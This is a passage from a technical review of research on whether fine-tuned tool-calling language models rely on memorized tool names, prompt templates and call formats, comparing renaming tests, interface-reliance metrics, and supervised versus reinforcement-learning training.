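SciWorld, with 26 names, fits the explanation, and so does WebShop, with two names and almost 4,000 recordings. The weather tools don't fit, because with 19 names and only 16 recordings for each they should be the strongest case for shortcuts, but the trained models almost never wrote an old weather name. SQLGym doesn't fit either. It has one name and 3,000 recordings, yet the trained models still wrote the old tag about twice per task. Low scores, never above 17 for any trained model, partly explain why SQLGym shows no gap.

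Task length is probably part of the explanation. If a model has a 5% chance of reverting to an old name at each step, it will complete 5 steps without reverting 77% of the time, but 20 steps only 36% of the time. Gu and colleagues make a similar point about tasks that end after one action, where mistakes can't accumulate. SciWorld and ALFWorld have by far the longest recordings and, among the multi-step environments, the most old names.

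The kind of name may also matter. SciWorld and ALFWorld use everyday phrases such as `go to` and `open`, which a model is likely to write in its reasoning just before it acts. A name like `get_historical_rain` doesn't occur in ordinary writing, so a model has to copy it from the list it is given. This would explain why the weather tools caused so little trouble, but confirming it would take an experiment that varies only the style of the names.

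The two shopping results show that the number of actions alone explains little about how far a model's score falls. Tajdini and colleagues replaced `search` and `click` with `find` and `press`, and AgentLM-7B lost 93% of its score. AgentGym uses the same two synonyms for WebShop, and trained Qwen3-14B lost 6%. Either the amount of training data or the base model could explain the difference. AgentLM learned from 351 WebShop recordings and started from Llama 2, while Qwen3-14B learned from 3,930 and started from a much newer model.

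Zeng and colleagues found some evidence that the starting model matters. They tested AgentLM on six kinds of task that were not in its training, using a combined score on which higher is better. Llama 2 7B scored 0.38 before training and 0.09 after training on the agent recordings alone, so the recordings made it worse at unfamiliar tasks. It scored 0.64 after training on the general conversations alone, almost as much as with the full mixture (0.67). The 70-billion-parameter model rose from 0.51 to 0.87 with the agent recordings alone, so it learned something from them that it could use on unfamiliar tasks.

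## Tests of whether a model follows the name or the documentation

If a model scores lower after a tool is renamed, it may have depended on the old name, or it may only cope badly with an unfamiliar prompt. Two research groups ran tests that separate these explanations better. Gu and colleagues offered each action under both its old name and a new one, and counted how often the model used each. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, kept a familiar tool name but changed the documentation, so that a model following the name would make mistakes.

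### One action under two names

In the two-name test, the prompt lists both names and explains that they do the same thing. In a knowledge-graph environment, for example, the entry for `get_relations` gives `list_relations` as an alias. Either name works, so the model's choice doesn't affect the result. Gu and colleagues ran every task twice, with the names in the opposite order the second time, because a model might pick whichever comes first.

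They summarize the counts in a number called Interface Reliance (IR). If a model uses the old name oₖ times and the synonym sₖ times in task k, then over K tasks

IR = exp( (1/K) Σₖ ln[(oₖ + α) / (sₖ + α)] )

The constant α keeps the ratio finite when a model never uses one of the names. Gu and colleagues set it to 1 and repeat the calculation with 0.5 and 2. An IR of 1 means no overall preference, and a higher value means a preference for the old name.

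Taking logarithms before averaging gives the geometric mean of the ratios. To justify this choice, Gu and colleagues describe two kinds of task that they saw with GPT-3.5. In one, the model used the old name 20 times and the synonym never. In the other, it used the synonym once and the old name never. With α = 1, the ratios are

(20 + 1) / (0 + 1) = 21 and (0 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.5

The ordinary average of 21 and 0.5 is 10.75, almost all of it from the first task. The geometric mean is √(21 × 0.5), or about 3.2, which is more balanced. Ideally, though, a model that chose each name in one of the two tasks would score 1, so the long task still counts for more.

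IR also depends on task length. If a model uses only the old name, n times per task, IR is (n + α)/α. With α = 1, IR is 2 for a task with one call and 21 for a task with 20 calls, although the model always uses the old name in both. IR values are therefore hard to compare between environments with short tasks and those with long ones.

The highest IR that Gu and colleagues report with α = 1 is 15.5, for AgentLM-13B on AgentBench's version of ALFWorld (their score tables call this model AgentLM-14B). They describe such values as how many times more often the model uses the old name. But IR here is 29.8 with α = 0.5 and 8.3 with α = 2, and all three values fit a model that used the old names about 14.5 times per task and never used the synonyms. The 15.5 would then reflect the length of the tasks as well as an exclusive preference for the old names. These names are the reply labels `THOUGHT`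 and `ACTION`, not household commands.

The AgentGym models are a better comparison because Gu and colleagues measured each one before and after training. The table shows IR with α = 1. The names in these four environments are real actions.

| Model | SciWorld | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Weather tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.88 → 7.69 | 0.99 → 4.37 | 1.05 → 1.55 | 0.96 → 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.22 → 4.20 | 0.99 → 1.75 | 1.08 → 1.80 | 0.84 → 1.69 |
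| Qwen3-8B | 0.53 → 2.65 | 1.00 → 1.42 | 0.94 → 1.22 | 1.05 → 0.95 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.79 → 3.94 | 1.02 → 1.13 | 0.98 → 1.11 | 0.85 → 0.93 |

On SciWorld, all four models preferred the synonyms before training and the original names afterwards. With the weather tools, their preferences showed little consistent change. This matches the test in which Gu and colleagues removed the original names, where the trained models kept writing them in SciWorld but almost never with the weather tools. Since the two tests agree, the trained models probably favored SciWorld's original names even when nothing was missing from the prompt.

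A model can prefer an original name for reasons other than training on recordings. In AgentBench's operating-system tasks, GPT-3.5 has an IR of 2.7, compared with 1.4 for AgentLM-13B. One of the original names in these tasks is `bash`, the name of a common command-line program, and its synonym is `exec`.

### No preference on the shopping site

AgentLM-13B has an IR of 1.00 on WebShop, although renaming `search` and `click` there cut its score from 61 to about 4. The value is 1.00 for all three settings of α. There are several ways to get this result:

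- The model made no calls that the program could count. Both counts are then zero, and the ratio is α/α = 1.
- It used both names equally often.
- It always took the name listed first, so the two runs cancelled out.

A few calls under one name would not produce an IR of 1.00. In a test of 200 tasks with α = 0.5, one call to `click` in each run of a single task would raise IR to 1.01, if the counts for the other tasks were balanced. So if a shortage of calls explains the 1.00, the model must have made almost none.

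AgentLM clearly wasn't working through WebShop tasks as usual with the old names. Its WebShop training recordings average about seven rounds, and seven old-name calls per task would give an IR of 8. Listing two names for each action may have broken the model, as renaming the actions did, but Gu and colleagues don't report its score or number of calls in this test, so we can't tell.

GPT-3.5 has an IR of 0.99 on the same site and shops there fairly successfully, so broken behaviour wouldn't explain every value near 1. GPT-3.5 probably used both names or followed their order. Qwen3-14B preferred the synonyms, with an IR of 0.45. Its IR varies from 0.33 to 0.59 depending on α, which would be consistent with only about two counted calls per task.

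An IR near 1 does not show that a model can work without the old name, even with plenty of calls. Trained Qwen3-14B has an IR of only 1.13 on AgentGym's ALFWorld, but renaming the actions lowered its score by 15 points.

### A familiar name with new documentation

Lv and colleagues built a small simulated service for looking up places in Beijing. Its 12 tools find a place's coordinates, phone number, district or category, calculate distances, and return ticket prices. Each question needs between one and six calls. Random strings replace the real place names and phone numbers, and the places in the test don't appear in the training data, so a model has to use the tools.

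The study trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 6,050 examples. One was trained for 800 steps to imitate correct sequences of tool calls. The other was trained for 280 steps by reinforcement learning, with 80% of the reward for a correct answer and 20% for the right format. Both saw the same tool names throughout training.

Lv and colleagues changed one tool at a time. The table shows the results for `get_adult_cost_by_name`, which returns adult ticket prices. Each score is the percentage of all 880 test requests answered correctly. Many of those requests don't need this tool, so the scores understate the effect on the requests that do.

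| What changes | Before training | Supervised, 800 steps | Reinforcement, 160 steps | Reinforcement, 280 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.3 | 82.3 | 81.8 | 91.4 |
| Name becomes `fetch_grownup_price_using_name` | 30.0 | 78.5 | 80.6 | 87.7 |
| Name becomes `get_1_adult_cost_by_name` | 29.2 | 66.9 | 82.3 | 90.9 |
| Name becomes `Tool_r6t7` | 21.6 | 66.8 | 72.7 | 79.2 |
| A working duplicate joins the list | 25.0 | 82.2 | 70.3 | 88.5 |
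| The description forbids the familiar tool, and a new tool gives the price | 20.6 | 40.8 | 63.6 | 64.3 |
| The documented multiplier changes from 0.5 to 0.1 | 28.0 | 68.9 | 83.1 | 92.3 |

Inserting `1_` into the name hurt the supervised model about four times as much as replacing the whole name with synonyms, and caused far more invalid calls. The name with `1_` still starts with `get_`, so the model could easily begin it correctly and then finish with the old name it learned in training. That error is less likely when the new name starts with `fetch_`.

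The tests with random identifiers are weaker evidence that the supervised model habitually follows the name than the point losses suggest. With `Tool_r6t7`, the supervised model lost 15.5 points and the untrained model lost 7.7. But the supervised model kept 81% of its accuracy, compared with 74% for the untrained model. The supervised model also kept a slightly larger share for the coordinate tool, but a slightly smaller one for the distance tool. It seems able to use the description about as well as the untrained model when the name carries no information.

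The difference is much clearer when the familiar tool name is still available but is the wrong choice. In this test, the description of `get_adult_cost_by_name` limits it to calculating service fees, and `fetch_grownup_price_using_name` now returns the ticket price. The supervised model lost 41.5 points, half its original accuracy. Lv and colleagues report that it called the forbidden tool at a rate of 23.4%, compared with 1.6% for the untrained model and 4.8% for the final reinforcement-trained model.

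The untrained model also lost 8.8 points, or 30% of its original accuracy, while hardly ever calling the forbidden tool. About half of that loss appeared when a duplicate price tool was added and both tools were allowed, so this model already had trouble with a second price tool. The supervised model lost nothing in that case, so its 41-point loss came from failing to follow the new documentation.

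A model can read a tool's description and still not follow it. Lv and colleagues described the distance tool as a connection test that only returns a fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai. In one failure printed in the paper, the model mentions this fixed distance in its reasoning, calls the tool anyway, and gives the result as the distance between two other places.

The supervised model also made an error when the multiplier changed. The price tool returns a discounted price, from which the model must calculate the original. In training, the discounted price was 0.5 times the original, but the new description changes the multiplier to 0.1. When the tool returned 18.8, the model wrote that the multiplier was 0.1 and then calculated 18.8 / 0.1 = 94. The correct answer is 188. Lv and colleagues attribute the mistake to the old multiplier of 0.5, but that would have given 37.6. A multiplier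 of 0.2, which the child-ticket tool had in training, would give 94. The model may have applied that tool's memorized multiplier, or just made an arithmetic mistake.

These last two tests change what a tool does, so they are not semantics-preserving perturbations. They are still fair tests of whether a model reads the documentation, because the documentation correctly describes the new behaviour.

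### Supervised and reinforcement learning

After 160 steps of reinforcement learning, the model's original accuracy was 81.8%, close to the supervised model's 82.3%, so these two versions are the fairest pair to compare. The reinforcement-trained version scored 23 points higher on the forbidden-name test, 14 higher with the changed multiplier and 15 higher with the inserted `1_`. With 880 requests, chance would account for only a few points of each difference.

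The supervised model did better only when a harmless duplicate tool was added to the list, because it ignored the duplicate. Its rate of calls to the duplicate was 1.1%, compared with 10.4% for the reinforcement-trained model and 13.7% for the untrained model. The two-name test measures the same kind of preference.

Error messages reveal another difference between the two methods. Lv and colleagues made the price tool fail while a working alternative stayed on the list. One version of the error reported only that the tool was unavailable, and another also named the tool to use instead.

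| Error message | Before training | Supervised, 800 steps | Reinforcement, 160 steps | Reinforcement, 280 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the failure | 20.7 | 45.7 | 40.6 | 54.3 |
| Also names the alternative | 23.2 | 48.9 | 71.0 | 88.5 |

Naming the alternative raised the supervised model's score by 3 points and the final reinforcement-trained model's by 34. In the printed cases, the supervised model often carried on as if a failed call had succeeded. Its training examples contained only successful calls, so they didn't teach it to treat a result as a warning.

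Lv and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning forces a model to examine the tool descriptions by penalizing wrong calls. That explanation is doubtful for tool names, because the names stayed fixed in training and the familiar one always earned the reward.

It seems more likely that reinforcement learning preserved the model's existing tendency to follow the documentation. The untrained model seldom called the forbidden price tool, and the rate rose slowly during reinforcement learning, from 1.0% after 40 steps to 4.8% after 280. For the other two tools, the rate ended slightly below the untrained model's. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, which may preserve more of its earlier behaviour than training it to copy calls it didn't generate.

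The training settings could also matter. The supervised run used a learning rate 30 times higher, and a lower rate might have preserved more. Lv and colleagues repeated both kinds of training with a live driving-distance service in place of the simulated distance tool and found the same general pattern.

### Reliance over the course of training

Lv and colleagues write that robustness declines with more training steps, but their summary of the forbidden-name test shows the supervised model losing less accuracy with more training. After 200 steps of training, the model lost 67.7% of its original accuracy on the test (44.4 points). After 800 steps, it lost 50.4% (41.5 points).

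The scores at each stage, again for the price tool, explain most of the contradiction.

| Training | Original | Forbidden name | Share kept | Random identifier | Changed multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 20.6 | 70% | 21.6 | 28.0 |
| Supervised, 200 steps | 65.6 | 21.1 | 32% | 59.2 | 72.8 |
| Supervised, 400 | 80.8 | 37.3 | 46% | 60.0 | 69.0 |
| Supervised, 600 | 81.6 | 39.8 | 49% | 65.7 | 69.3 |
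| Supervised, 800 | 82.3 | 40.8 | 50% | 66.8 | 68.9 |
| Reinforcement, 40 steps | 54.0 | 44.2 | 82% | 52.8 | 61.1 |
| Reinforcement, 80 | 73.6 | 60.6 | 82% | 62.5 | 79.7 |
| Reinforcement, 160 | 81.8 | 63.6 | 78% | 72.7 | 83.1 |
| Reinforcement, 240 | 91.5 | 64.4 | 70% | 79.4 | 92.4 |
| Reinforcement, 280 | 91.4 | 64.3 | 70% | 79.2 | 92.3 |

On the forbidden-name test, supervised training did most of its damage in the first 200 steps, and the model then recovered part of the loss. The claim of a steady decline fits reinforcement learning better, since the share of its original-interface accuracy that the model kept on altered requests fell from 82% to 70%. The model still answered more altered requests correctly at the end of reinforcement learning than at the start, but its accuracy on the original interface grew faster.

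The test with the changed multiplier shows the clearest decline during supervised training. Between steps 200 and 800, accuracy on the original rule rose by 17 points, while accuracy on the new rule fell by 4. This is consistent with the model gradually memorizing the old rule.

Any loss measured at step 200 is hard to interpret, however, because the model's score on the original prompts was unusually low. The model did better with the changed multiplier than with the original one, and its score rose to 84.7% when Lv and colleagues padded the requests with irrelevant chat. On the original prompts it made only about 2.2 calls per task, compared with 2.9 at the end of training, so it was probably skipping necessary steps.

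Gu and colleagues also tracked reliance during training. They trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes through the recordings used for AgentLM and tested it after each pass. In the database environment, the original score and IR rose early in training while the renamed scores fell. Later, the renamed scores recovered and IR fell slightly. A developer who stopped as soon as the original score looked good could have picked one of the most brittle versions.

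More training doesn't always bring a recovery. In the operating-system environment, the recovery was weaker and appeared mainly with meaningless symbols. On SciWorld, the gap stayed large for both Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B through all eight passes, and their IR stayed high.

Both studies found early damage followed by partial recovery, but the similarity may be a coincidence. They used different models, tools and measures, and neither repeated its runs with other random seeds. Still, both show that versions of a model with nearly equal scores on the original interface can score differently on a changed one. For example, between steps 400 and 800, Lv and colleagues' supervised model gained 1.5 points on the original tools but almost 7 with a random identifier.

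### Tools stored in the model's weights

Some developers train a model to work without any documentation in the prompt, so the model has to store the whole tool catalogue in its weights. *ToolSense* (Hathidara, Sistla and colleagues, 2026) examined models that do this with a separate token for each tool, and tested what they had learned about the tools.

The model first learns to produce the right token from a tool's description, for about 47,000 tools. It then learns to produce the token from a user's request, using about 195,000 examples. When the model searches for a tool, a program normally blocks any output that doesn't correspond to a real tool.

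On a standard test, a version of Gemma 3 4B trained this way included a correct tool among its first 50 suggestions for 95.7% of requests. The requests in that test are long and detailed, like the training examples. On 500 shorter requests, closer to what a person would write, the figure fell to 43.8%. A general search model that compares the request with the tools' descriptions scored 47.0% on the standard test and 55.6% on the shorter requests.

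Hathidara and colleagues then asked the model multiple-choice questions about what its tools do, giving each tool's token but not its name or description. After the second stage of training, the model was much better at finding tools but had lost most of what it could report about them. Its accuracy on these questions fell from 55.4% after the first stage to 31.4% after the second, where guessing would give 25%. On yes-or-no questions, its accuracy fell from 57.8% to exactly 50%.

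The wording of the training requests doesn't explain this. When Hathidara and colleagues used short, realistic requests in the second stage of training instead, the model found a correct tool for 87.8% of the realistic test requests, but its multiple-choice score was 26.0%. So a model can learn which token goes with which request without being able to answer simple questions about the tool.

The questions may also underestimate the model's knowledge, because training it to produce only tool tokens could weaken its ability to answer questions of any kind. One related model got 34.4% of the yes-or-no questions right. Half of the correct answers were "yes" and half "no", so guessing should give about 50%. Something other than missing knowledge must have affected its answers.

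The loss isn't inevitable either. Versions of Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma 3 12B that also used one token per tool scored between 62% and 76% on the multiple-choice questions after both stages. The small Gemma model did better with LoRA, a method that freezes most of the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. With several kinds of first-stage exercise, it scored 41.7% with LoRA, compared with 29.8% when training changed all the weights.

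*Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models with a memory-saving form of LoRA and used ordinary tool names. The models plan maintenance and monitoring tasks for industrial equipment, using a fixed catalogue of 23 tools. A stronger model read the full documentation and helped write about 1,700 training examples, some describing the tools and others giving complete plans. The small models learned from these examples without the documentation in their prompts.

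The test used 30 new scenarios and scored each plan by how closely its tools matched those in a reference plan, with 1 being a perfect match. Before training, Gemma 4 E4B scored 0.47 with the documentation in its prompt and 0 without it. After training, it scored about 0.64 without the documentation, using a prompt that was 95% shorter. Training also taught the model to write plans, so the higher score doesn't show that learning about the tools in training works better than having their documentation in the prompt. A fairer comparison would use a trained model that also had the documentation.

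Both kinds of model have problems when the catalogue changes, but not always the same ones. If a developer renames `get_weather` to `lookup_weather`, a model that uses a special token for the tool can keep using the same token, because a program can connect it to the new name. A model like Shemla and colleagues' writes the name as ordinary text, so it would keep writing `get_weather` until someone retrained it or translated its calls.

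Changes to what a tool does are harder to handle. If the weather tool starts to require a country code, a new description won't help either model unless it is included in the model's prompt or training data. The first design has no learned token for an entirely new tool, and the second has no learned name for it. Shemla and colleagues accept this limitation and note that a changed catalogue requires more training.

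A developer could instead put the updated documentation back into the prompt. The documentation would then conflict with what the model memorized, as in the forbidden-name test. Shemla and colleagues kept their catalogue fixed, so it is not known whether their models would follow the new documentation or what they memorized.

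## Changes to the prompt template and the call format

A developer can keep every tool's name and description the same and still change most of the text a model reads and writes. For example, moving a model to a new agent framework usually brings a new chat template. Researchers use the word "format" for several things, and a model may still work after a change to one of them but fail after a change to another. The table shows five of these, using the weather tool as an example.

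| Part of the format | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Layout of the tool definitions | A JSON object becomes a Markdown heading with a list of arguments |
| Syntax of the call | The model must write XML instead of JSON |
| Key names inside the call | `arguments` becomes `args` |
| Wording of the instructions | "Answer the question" becomes "Reply with the answer only" |
| Layout of the returned result | `{"temperature": 25}` becomes "temperature is 25" |

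Here is the same call in JSON, XML and Python style:

```json
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"location": "Paris, France", "units": "celsius"}}
```

```xml
<call name="get_weather">
  <location>Paris, France</location>
  <units>celsius</units>
</call>
```

```python
get_weather(location="Paris, France", units="celsius")
```

The tool and the values are the same in both versions. The XML version doesn't show whether a value such as `10` is a number or text, so some XML formats also include the type.

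Version 4 of the Berkeley leaderboard tests format sensitivity, according to *BFCL-v4*, EvalScope's guide to running the benchmark. Models on the leaderboard can use a provider's function-calling interface or read their tools from an ordinary prompt. A tester can vary the format freely only with an ordinary prompt, because a provider's interface fixes most of it. The leaderboard reports format sensitivity but leaves it out of the overall score, so a model could rank highly even if it worked well in only one format.

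### A renamed key and a reworded result

Lv and colleagues tested their Beijing place-lookup models with changed call formats as well as changed tool names. In one test, they renamed the key that holds a call's arguments from `args` to `arguments`. (Their main text describes the reverse change, but the printed prompts show this one.) The new prompt included a complete sample call with the new key.

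In another test, they changed the layout of the results. They describe replacing JSON with Markdown tables or plain text logs, but their printed example shows a smaller change, from `{"location": "116.350646,40.222574"}` to `{location is 116.350646,40.222574}`. The table compares both tests with the one in which a random identifier replaced the name of the ticket-price tool. Scores are percentages of requests answered correctly.

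| Model | Original | New call key | New result layout | Tool name becomes `Tool_r6t7` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.3 | 31.8 | 29.3 | 21.6 |
| Supervised, 800 steps | 82.3 | 81.6 | 82.2 | 66.8 |
| Reinforcement, 160 steps | 81.8 | 81.5 | 81.9 | 72.7 |
| Reinforcement, 280 steps | 91.4 | 92.4 | 90.5 | 79.2 |

Neither format change made a noticeable difference to the trained models, although the new key affected every call they made. The random identifier affected only one of the 12 tools but hurt the supervised model far more than either format change did.

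This is surprising if repetition alone causes memorization, because every recorded call contained `args`, so that string appeared in the training data far more often than any tool's name. The difference probably arises because the prompt showed the new key in its place inside a sample call. A model can copy that layout directly, but it has to select the right tool from 12 before it can copy a new name.

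The new key, `arguments`, was also an easy one. Qwen3's template uses it, and the starting model, from the previous Qwen generation, may well have seen it before. The program running the tools may also have accepted either key. Lv and colleagues report accuracy and the number of calls for this test, but not how often the models wrote `args`.

Other fine-tuned models have failed when only the format changed. AgentLM-14B, for example, scored zero on household tasks when Gu and colleagues replaced the two labels in its replies with meaningless ones. However, a new code tag in database queries made almost no difference to the Qwen3-14B they had trained. A meaningless key such as `z1` would therefore have been a more demanding test of Lv and colleagues' models than `arguments`.

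Lv and colleagues also switched the service from place lookup to medical registration, which gave all 12 tools new names but kept the dependencies between them. The supervised model's score fell by 23 points to 59.2, while the final reinforcement-trained model's fell by less than 4 points to 87.8. Because the requests and subject also changed, the supervised model's loss can't be attributed to the new names alone. Still, that model handled new content much worse than a new layout.

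### Training on one template or nine

If fine-tuning on one format teaches a model to depend on it, varying the format during training should help. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence did this for *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six open models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. During mid-training, the stage between general pre-training and final tuning, they used all nine combinations of three formats for tool definitions (JSON, XML and Markdown) and three for calls (JSON, XML and XML with types). They wrote 40% of the tool definitions in XML and 40% in Markdown, and half of the calls in XML.

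The team wanted the models to learn what tools mean and how to choose between them instead of overfitting to one syntax. They made Markdown the default format for tool definitions at inference because it used 18.5% fewer tokens than JSON on their data. The savings were largest for small tools, up to about 48%, because punctuation makes up a larger share of a short JSON definition.

Some of the early programs that produced these shorter layouts lost information. For example, the short version of an airline-reservation tool omitted the fields of its passenger argument, which were in a separate shared definition. The models sometimes wrote `date_of_birth` where the tool required `dob`, which caused errors and retries. In one evaluation, fixing the bug raised accuracy on the Berkeley leaderboard's single-turn tests from 74.65% to 76.98%, averaged over six of the format combinations.

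The model had to guess `date_of_birth` because the prompt never gave the correct name. An experimenter who couldn't see the converted text could easily have mistaken those errors for brittleness, since `date_of_birth` is a familiar name that a model might write from habit. To compare formats fairly, experimenters therefore have to check that each version contains the same information. Even a bug that affects only some tools can shift the average by more than two points, which is as large as many of the differences between models in robustness tests.

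Wang, Wang and colleagues took the opposite approach in *ACLArena* (2026), a study of what a model forgets as it learns one skill after another. They converted all their source data to Qwen3's template and dropped any examples they couldn't parse. The data had used several call formats, including code snippets, various kinds of JSON and special search tags. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, then search, then online shopping support, and finally following instructions.

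Wang and colleagues give two reasons for this. A model that has to learn several ways of writing the same operation trains on fewer examples of each, which may make it harder to transfer skills between tasks. A single format also needs only one parser, the program that finds and reads the calls.

The model still forgot earlier skills despite the shared format. Its score on a search benchmark was 13.3 before any of this training, 45.2 after the search stage and 14.6 after the shopping stage. Its mathematics score also fell during the shopping stage, from 23.3 to 6.0, so the damage went beyond tool calling. The search score recovered to 33.5 after the instruction-following stage, which didn't train the model to search. Much of the search ability must therefore have survived the shopping stage in some form, even though the model wasn't using it successfully.

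Both teams converted their source data to a common structure, but the K2 Team then varied the text that the models saw. The teams disagree about whether a model should see the same information in one layout or several. One could test this directly by training two copies of a model on the same examples, one with a single template and the other with several, and then giving both a template that neither had seen. Neither team reports this comparison in its account of its template, so their choices are weak evidence about what makes a model robust.

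Nine combinations may not have been enough. When the K2 Team evaluated its largest model after reinforcement learning, the remaining weaknesses included the formats of unfamiliar agent frameworks. The team addressed these with another round of supervised training on demonstrations. Besides syntax, an agent framework determines how a task proceeds and what feedback the model gets, so practice with different brackets and tags may not prepare a model for an unfamiliar framework.

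### Answering yes or no instead of writing JSON

*Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) removed the structured call. Its prompt describes each tool in ordinary language. The model first thinks about which tools are relevant, then lists every tool with YES or NO beside it, and a simple program reads the list. For the weather tool, the model would write something like "Weather lookup – YES".

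Ten general models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4, selected tools using both the lists and the usual structured calls. Each model answered 16 customer-service requests and 16 mental-health requests, with an original and a reworded prompt for each, five times for every combination of call format and prompt. An answer counted as correct only if it selected exactly the right set of tools. Over 6,400 trials, accuracy rose from 69.1% with structured calls to 87.5% with the lists.

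The gain was much larger for open models (58.7% to 84.8%) than for closed ones (79.6% to 90.2%). Johnson and colleagues suggest that closed models have had more training on structured calls, which would leave less room for improvement. This would fit the idea that a model's skill with a format depends on how much it was trained on that format, but the researchers didn't have access to the training data to check their explanation.

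Two models account for nearly half of the total gain. Kimi K2 improved from 40% to 90% and Llama 4 Scout from 38% to 72%, while the other eight gained about 12 points on average. A model that failed only the 14 of 32 requests that needed several tools at once would have scored 56%, and Kimi and Scout scored lower than that with structured calls. Johnson and colleagues found that requests for several tools generally failed more often with structured calls. This could be due to how models or their hosting services handle multiple calls, as well as any difficulty with JSON.

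The experiment also changes much more than the syntax. The list method has a separate step for choosing tools, asks the model to think first, and makes it consider every tool by name. With structured calls, the model chooses tools and responds to the user in the same step. A fairer test of JSON would keep the separate step and the full list, but ask for the answers as JSON true or false values. The tools also took no arguments, so the results don't show how well the method would work for calls that need them, such as a city and a temperature scale.

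Plain language didn't make the models less sensitive to wording. When GPT-5 nano rewrote the instructions and tool descriptions, accuracy with the list method fell from 89.6% to 85.3%, while accuracy with structured calls rose from 68.4% to 69.9%. The list method was much more accurate with either version, but it depended more on Johnson and colleagues' original wording.

### How instructions affect the decision to call

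Rewording an instruction can also make a model stop using a tool it is able to use. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested six general open models on questions about molecules, graphs, music, tables and mathematics. It used five versions of the instructions for each subject, none of which mentioned tools. A fixed description of the tools came before each version, and the models called a tool by writing a line of plain text.

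The researchers asked Qwen3-8B for the number of heavy atoms in a molecule, wording the question five ways. The model called the tool under four of the wordings and answered correctly each time. Under the other, which showed the molecule before the question, it tried to count the atoms itself and got the answer wrong. When the researchers put the tool's result in the prompt, it answered correctly under all five wordings.

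Its ability to understand the result never changed, only whether it asked for the result. If c is the share of questions on which a model makes a call, its accuracy is

A = a₀ + c(a₁ − a₀)

where a₁ is its accuracy when it calls a tool and a₀ its accuracy when it doesn't. On the molecule questions, a₁ was between 97% and 100%. Suppose that a model is right 98% of the time with the tool and 45% without it. If a new wording cuts its calls from 100% to 57% of questions, and these two accuracies stay the same, its overall accuracy falls from 98% to about 75%.

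Modrzejewski and Radzikowski mainly wanted to know whether wording affects comparisons between models. For each pair of models, they calculated the difference in accuracy under every wording, then measured the spread between the largest and smallest differences. On the molecule questions, the median spread was 17 points when the models decided whether to call a tool, and 2 points when the prompt already contained the tool's result. In four of the 15 pairs, each model beat the other by more than 5 points under at least one wording.

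Part of this comes from instructions that conflict with using a tool. The wording that asked for the answer alone reduced calls the most overall, though no single wording was the worst for every model. With it, Qwen2.5-72B called a tool on at most 3% of questions, compared with at least 61% under the other wordings. Skipping the call is consistent with following that instruction literally, so the drop isn't clear evidence of brittleness. But removing the phrase hardly helped Qwen3-8B, whose calls depended on other details of the wording and of the tool description.

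The calling interface also made a large difference. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave three of the models the same tools through their native interfaces, the tool-calling formats built by the models' developers. All three then called a tool on every molecule question under every wording. With plain-text calls, wording had affected 10 of 12 comparisons between these models more than it did without tools, but this happened in none of the comparisons with the native interfaces. Changing the description of the plain-text tools also removed the problem for the three models tested with it, so solving it did not require the native syntax.

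This result may not contradict Johnson and colleagues' finding that ordinary language worked better than native calls, because the two studies measured different things. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's models could omit a necessary tool call, and their native interfaces prevented that. Johnson and colleagues' list method also prevented it, by requiring a yes or no for every tool. In both studies, the format that worked better made it harder for the model to skip deciding whether to call a tool, which may matter more than whether the call contains JSON.

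Native interfaces didn't solve the problem everywhere. On questions about tables, where the model still has to combine the values the tools return, Mistral Small called a tool on between 28% and 90% of questions, depending on the prompt's wording. The study also provides little evidence on how models choose between similar tools or fill in arguments, because the molecule and graph tools could answer the questions directly. Because it tested only general models, it can't show whether narrow fine-tuning reduces or increases sensitivity to the prompt, but it does show that this sensitivity can exist without such training.

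### Unreadable calls and wrong calls

A new format can lower a model's score in two ways. The model may choose the wrong tool or values, or it may choose correctly but write a call that the program can't read. If P is the share of calls that the parser can read, and R is the share of those that are correct, then

accuracy = P × R

Suppose a tool caller gets 90% of requests right in JSON but only 60% after a switch to XML. If it still writes JSON for a third of the requests and is right on 90% of the rest, its choice of tools may be just as good as before. If every call is valid XML but only 60% are correct, the new format has made its decisions worse. A parser that accepts both formats would restore the score only in the first case.

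The calculation can still mislead if the unreadable calls come mostly from hard requests. R would then cover easier requests than before, and could stay at 90% even though the model had become worse at choosing tools. It is safer to read the rejected calls by another method and score them too. For example, when untrained Qwen3-8B kept writing the old `sql` tag in Gu and colleagues' database test, some of the queries inside those tags may have been correct.

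General models rarely write unreadable calls in a familiar format. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often four Llama and Qwen models produced valid JSON on two collections of tool-use tasks in *TOOLSPEC*, a study of how to generate calls faster. The JSON was valid at least 99.5% of the time in seven of the eight cases, and the exception was Llama 3.2 3B, at 93.4% on one collection. So when a general model does badly in its usual format, most of its errors must come from the choice of tool or the arguments. A model may be much less reliable in an unfamiliar format, so a test in one needs its own count of unreadable calls.

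A model with no training in tool calling may have trouble with the call format. When Wang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to search without first showing the model examples, the share of correctly formatted output fell and more answers ran past the length limit. They therefore used supervised training to teach the format, then reinforcement learning to improve the model's decisions. Fine-tuning on a fixed format is useful for this reason, even if it also creates habits that cause problems later.

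The K2 Team also separates the two kinds of failure during reinforcement learning. A malformed call counts as the model's mistake and can reduce its reward. If the surrounding software crashes, the team discards the whole group of attempts at that task, because a score of zero would penalize the model for a failure it didn't cause. Recorded data can have similar problems. None of the 96,050 examples in one set of coding-agent recordings passed the team's general converter, but a small program written for that set recovered 86,842.

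## What happens when the training data or objective is changed

If fine-tuned tool callers depend on familiar names, hiding those names during training should make them fail less often when the names change. Training methods of this kind therefore also test for memorization. They are most informative when researchers train a second copy of the model without the method and test both copies on a held-out perturbation, a kind of interface change that was not in the training data. Without that test, researchers can't rule out that the model may only have memorized several interfaces instead of one.

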